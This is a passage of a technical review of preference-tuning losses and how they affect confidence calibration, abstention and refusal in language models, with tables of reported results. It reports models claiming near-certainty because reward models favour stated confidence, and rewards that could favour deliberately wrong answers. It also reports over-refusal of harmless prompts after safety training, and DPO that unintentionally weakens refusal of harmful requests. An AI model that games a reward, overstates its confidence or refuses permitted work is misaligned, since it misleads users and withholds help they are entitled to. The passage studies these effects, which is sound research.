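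To find the cause, they added a line with a random confidence score to the responses in RewardBench, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two responses were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the higher score, even when annotators had rejected the original response. The implicit rewards of a DPO model had the same bias. Since the scores contained no information about quality, this is good evidence that the reward models reward stated confidence itself.

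Newer reward models still score hedged answers lower. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time, by putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

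Fein and colleagues largely corrected this without retraining. They took the difference between the average internal representations of hedged and direct answers, and removed that component before the layer that computes the reward. Afterwards, each model preferred direct answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those it had ranked incorrectly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 per cent. A similar correction for labels of low, medium and high confidence was less reliable. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

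Rescaling the rewards can't remove such a bias. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the reward of any answer given with high stated confidence. With $\beta=0.1$, ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of stating high rather than low confidence by $e^5$, or about 150. A focal term with $\gamma=2$ would shrink the bonus to about 0.19 and the factor to about 6, which would still make the model more confident in its wrong answers.

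### Training on pairs that differ only in confidence

Leng and colleagues changed the pairs instead. They made two copies of each response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score, and fine-tuned an existing reward model with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_w,\text{high})-r(y_w,\text{low})\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_l,\text{low})-r(y_l,\text{high})\bigr).$$

This trains the reward model to favour high confidence in preferred responses and low confidence in rejected ones. The method needs no correctness labels because it uses preference as a proxy for correctness. Leng and colleagues use the name PPO-M for PPO with the corrected reward model. Their DPO version, CDPO, adds the same two terms to the standard DPO loss, with implicit rewards in place of $r$.

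A third method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) from the response, computes the reward $\hat r$ of what remains, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$. The reward used in training is

$$\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

The table shows the ECE of stated confidence when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The PPO columns are for Llama-3 8B and the DPO columns for Mistral 7B.

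| ECE | PPO | PPO, asked for confidence | PPO-M | PPO-C | DPO | DPO, extra pairs | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 87.0 | 80.6 | 67.7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 17.7 | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 29.1 | 21.2 | 10.4 |
| Object Counting | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 | 51.5 | 43.4 | 39.6 |
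| Professional knowledge | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 | 43.2 | 36.5 | 25.7 |
| Average | 41.1 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 39.5 | 32.5 | 26.4 |

The second column is for a run in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, but the reward model had not been corrected for its bias. On all six datasets, the ECE was within about a point of the error rate, so the model must have claimed near-total certainty for almost every answer. Its average AUROC was 0.51.

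Ordinary tuning harmed calibration much less. Before PPO or DPO, the average ECE was 42.6 for Llama and 39.6 for Mistral, so plain PPO slightly lowered it and plain DPO left it unchanged. Leng and colleagues describe PPO as degrading calibration, which fits their Mistral results better than these Llama results.

CDPO cut the average ECE by 13 points compared with DPO, but more than half of that came from further training. The "extra pairs" column is for a model that continued with ordinary DPO on the same responses, without confidence scores, and its ECE fell by 7 points. The confidence pairs seem to have improved discrimination, since average AUROC was 0.61 for CDPO, 0.54 for the model with extra pairs and 0.55 for plain DPO. Calibration worsened on SciQ, where ECE rose to 9.7 while AUROC reached 0.72, perhaps because the model had become underconfident on easy questions.

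PPO-C had the lowest average ECE of the PPO runs, but its average AUROC was 0.54, about the same as plain PPO's, so it seems to have lowered stated confidence fairly uniformly. Another problem is that the formula is linear in $s$, so the reward is highest at full confidence for any above-average response and at zero confidence for any below-average one. The absolute loss that CATTO applies to token probabilities has the same problem.

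A focal or polynomial term only changes the weights of existing pairs. Few of these pairs contain the same answer stated with different levels of confidence, so reweighting them can't teach a model to be less confident when it is wrong. New pairs with this contrast can, but they show only whether confidence should rise or fall, not by how much.

For example, suppose a model makes claims that are right 70 per cent of the time, and can state a confidence of either 90 or 10 per cent. The reference model uses the two equally often, and the preferred answer in training is 90 for right claims and 10 for wrong ones. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal DPO policy states 90 per cent almost every time. With a focal term of $\gamma=2$, it does so 96 per cent of the time, and its average stated confidence is 87 per cent. A polynomial term with $\varepsilon=8$ brings the average back to 90. Plain DPO with $\beta=1$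 gives an average of 66 per cent, which looks well calibrated because it is close to the model's accuracy, but the policy is mixing 90s and 10s at random.

Changing the pairs can also make the answers themselves more accurate. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method that reverses the label when the preferred response contains invented facts and adds a margin to the DPO loss. For Qwen2.5-14B, reversing these labels cut the hallucination rate from 3.2 to 0.8 per cent. A focal term would have kept the wrong labels and changed only how much each pair counted in the loss.

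### Confidence in a model's own answers

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU. They showed each model a question with one of its four options presented as the answer, in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct.

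The models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when they stated confidence as a percentage and 27 when they chose from verbal ratings such as "somewhat high". Presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it lowered the ECE by almost the same amounts.

This overstates how much the remedy would help in practice. The test included all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and lowering confidence on every answer would have reduced the ECE. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it chose, which is right far more often, so a uniform reduction could make it underconfident.

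In the same setup, the average ECE of stated percentages was 39 for the base models and 61 for the post-trained models in their usual chat format. Always claiming certainty would give 75. Like other comparisons of training stages, this one can't isolate the effect of the preference loss. The effect of the speaker is as large as that of many training methods, so a study comparing losses should keep the conversation format fixed.

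### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a reward that depends on how far the stated confidence is from the outcome. Their models write out their reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the expected reward is also highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

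Cross-entropy is also proper, but here it could favour deliberately wrong answers. A model that reported its confidence honestly would have an expected reward equal to its chance of success, $p$, minus the entropy of the outcome. That is −0.19 at $p=0.5$ and zero at $p=0$, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would beat an honest attempt with less than about a 65 per cent chance of success. Damani and colleagues proved that bounded proper scores, such as the Brier score, avoid this problem when suitably scaled.

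The model is Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some or all of the relevant paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions before training. The last column is an average over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.54 | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 46 |
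| Reward for correctness, separate confidence model | 63.0 | 0.66 | 7 | 24 |
| Reward for correctness and Brier score | 62.1 | 0.69 | 3 | 21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the ECE equals the error rate, so the model's stated confidence was almost always 100%. Adding the Brier term reduced the ECE to 3 and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also gave the lowest ECE on the other datasets, but that ECE was still high, at 21. The answer probability of the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than that of the Brier-trained model's stated confidence, but its ECE was 36. The token probabilities therefore already separated right from wrong answers on these questions and mainly needed rescaling.

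In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that stated confidence is better than a separate confidence model. They found that separate models overfit easily, and their own model's Brier score on unfamiliar questions worsened from 0.184 to 0.258 as training continued. When they stopped training earlier, its AUROC exceeded that of stated confidence trained with Damani and colleagues' reward by 0.16 on familiar questions and 0.08 on unfamiliar ones. Language models thus appear to contain more information about their likely mistakes than even well-trained stated confidence conveys.

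Longer answers need a separate confidence for each claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama-3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence for each. They then checked the claims against retrieved evidence and had a larger model correct the confidences. For DPO, they used the corrected response as preferred and the original as rejected. The two responses in each pair made the same claims and differed only in the confidences and the reasoning behind them.

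On FactBench, a set of open-ended factual requests, this step raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648, but the ECE also rose from 15.7 to 15.9 and the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.214. The model got better at separating true from false claims, but its confidence levels did not become more accurate, which is roughly what one would expect from pairs that give only a direction. On biographies, the ECE fell from 43.8 to 19.5, but accuracy also rose by 15.5 points, which would by itself explain most of the fall.

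Liu and Wang also tried a reward that combined factual accuracy with the Brier score. About 95 per cent of the resulting confidences were above 0.9, which they attribute partly to the growing share of correct claims during training. They conclude that the two aims need separate training stages. Their evidence is mainly the AUROC, which was 0.667 for the staged method and 0.621 for the best combined one. The ECE was nearly the same, at 13.6 for the staged method and 14.3 for the combined one, and the combined method had the better Brier score, 0.188 compared with 0.195.

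### Three kinds of refusal

A model can be right or wrong to decline a request, for different reasons. Safety training is meant to make it refuse harmful requests, such as how to poison a neighbour. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, usually because the wording resembles that of a harmful one. Abstaining means not answering because the model doesn't know, as with an obscure date.

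Safety training can increase both safe responses and refusals of harmless prompts. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on safety data raised the share of safe responses to WildChat prompts from 86 to 94 per cent, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 92 to 81 per cent. Some other ways of choosing the preference pairs made every response safe but cut the share of harmless prompts answered to as little as 52 per cent. *DOG-DPO* (2026) notes that a model that refuses everything more often will also resist more attacks, so a safety test has to include harmless prompts.

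Only abstention depends directly on the probability of being right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 50 per cent. But models abstain for other reasons too. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested what happens when a prompt offers "unknown" as an option. Without this option, GPT-5.4-nano got 62 per cent of a set of logic problems right. With it, the model abstained on 69 per cent of the answerable problems. Models abstained this way more often after instruction tuning. A higher abstention rate after preference tuning would therefore be weak evidence that a model had got better at recognising what it doesn't know.

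### When training to refuse weakens refusal

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more harmful requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and had each model write two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose the preferred response when both were of the same kind. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

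| Refusal rate, per cent | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4 | 33.4 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The cause was likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability along with the rejected one. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also made similar refusals less likely, including the preferred one, and much of the lost probability went to compliant answers.

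Razin and colleagues showed the mechanism more clearly in a smaller experiment, where they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. They attribute this to the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. They turned that similarity into a score, and training on pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the preferred response's probability.

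DPO raised refusal rates when trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response also prevented the fall in refusal, but raised refusal less. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two responses of the same kind. Training only on two-refusal pairs, or only on pairs with no refusal, reduced refusal about as much as training on all the data. These results strongly suggest that the choice of pairs caused the fall.

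A focal or polynomial term would not remove this mechanism. For any one pair, the gradient of the modified loss points in the same direction as plain DPO's and differs only in size. With very small training steps, training on that pair alone would follow the same path at a different speed, so the same amount of probability would have moved elsewhere by the time the gap between the two responses reached a given size. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement with IPO, which has a finite target gap, so limiting the gap doesn't prevent it. The added term can change the path only by changing how much each pair counts relative to the others.

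### How loss terms would weight refusal pairs

A refusal and a compliant answer are often easy to tell apart, so their preference probability may soon reach 0.9. Two similar refusals are harder to separate and may still be near 0.5. The table assumes that 30 per cent of pairs contain a refusal and a compliant answer and 70 per cent contain two similar refusals, roughly as in Razin and colleagues' data. It gives the push on each pair's score difference and the share of the total push that comes from the refusal–compliance pairs.

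| Loss | Refusal against compliance, $p=0.9$ | Two refusals, $p=0.5$ | Share from refusal against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.100 | 0.500 | 8% |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 0.003 | 0.298 | 0.4% |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=2$ | 0.280 | 1.000 | 11% |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=8$ | 0.820 | 2.500 | 12% |

Under every loss, the refusal–compliance pairs start with a 30 per cent share, because all pairs begin at 0.5. With the focal term, these pairs soon have almost no influence, and training consists almost entirely of distinguishing one refusal from another. A focal term could therefore worsen the fall in refusal on data like these. The polynomial term leaves the useful refusal–compliance pairs with a slightly larger share, but it also pushes harder on the two-refusal pairs, so its net effect is hard to predict. The shares are only a rough guide, because pairs also differ in how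 much they move the network's weights.

The prediction is different if the dataset contains only refusal–compliance pairs. A focal term would then end the training signal early, so refusal would rise less, and the model would probably refuse fewer harmless requests. A positive $\varepsilon$ would keep pushing the model towards refusal, which should increase both overall refusal and refusal of harmless requests.

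*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) argues that plain DPO already stops too early for safety training, because its push on the refusal fades once the refusal is slightly ahead of the harmful answer. How soon this happens depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 5 units of log-probability relative to the reference model reduces the push from 0.5 at the start to 0.38. At the same $\beta$, by the time $p=0.9$, the odds of the refusal against that harmful answer have grown about 3.5-billion-fold. If the model still complies with the request, it is probably writing a different harmful answer, and pushing harder on the same pair may not help much.

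An extreme target can help with abstention. Suppose annotators prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right 60 per cent of the time, answering wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. Suppose also that these are the only two possible replies, that the reference model answers half the time, and that $\beta=0.1$. The ideal plain DPO policy then answers 98 per cent of the time. With the focal term it answers 82 per cent of the time, and with the polynomial term at $\varepsilon=8$ it answers practically always. If right and wrong answers matter equally, answering every time is the best policy, so the polynomial term gives the best decisions here even though its preference probability is the worst calibrated. An extreme target is a disadvantage for a borderline request that 60 per cent of annotators would refuse, since the model would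 almost never give the answer that the other 40 per cent preferred.

All these predictions are untested. Liu and colleagues evaluated FocalPO on chat, truthfulness and mathematics, and the Poly-DPO experiments used image generators. A first test could repeat Razin and colleagues' experiment with each loss term, which would need only small models and their own responses. It should also include plain DPO at $\beta=0.27$ as a control, and harmless prompts to measure needless refusal.

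Refusal can also fall when preference tuning has nothing to do with safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2-1B with DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which mostly reward helpfulness. Average refusal of harmful requests fell by 32 points in a version whose pretraining ended with web text and by 24 points in one that ended with text about safety. On this kind of data, a focal term should preserve more refusal than plain DPO at the same $\beta$, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A large positive $\varepsilon$ should preserve less than plain DPO. Because the two versions refused about equally often before DPO but lost different amounts of refusal, a fair comparison of losses has to start every run from the same checkpoint.
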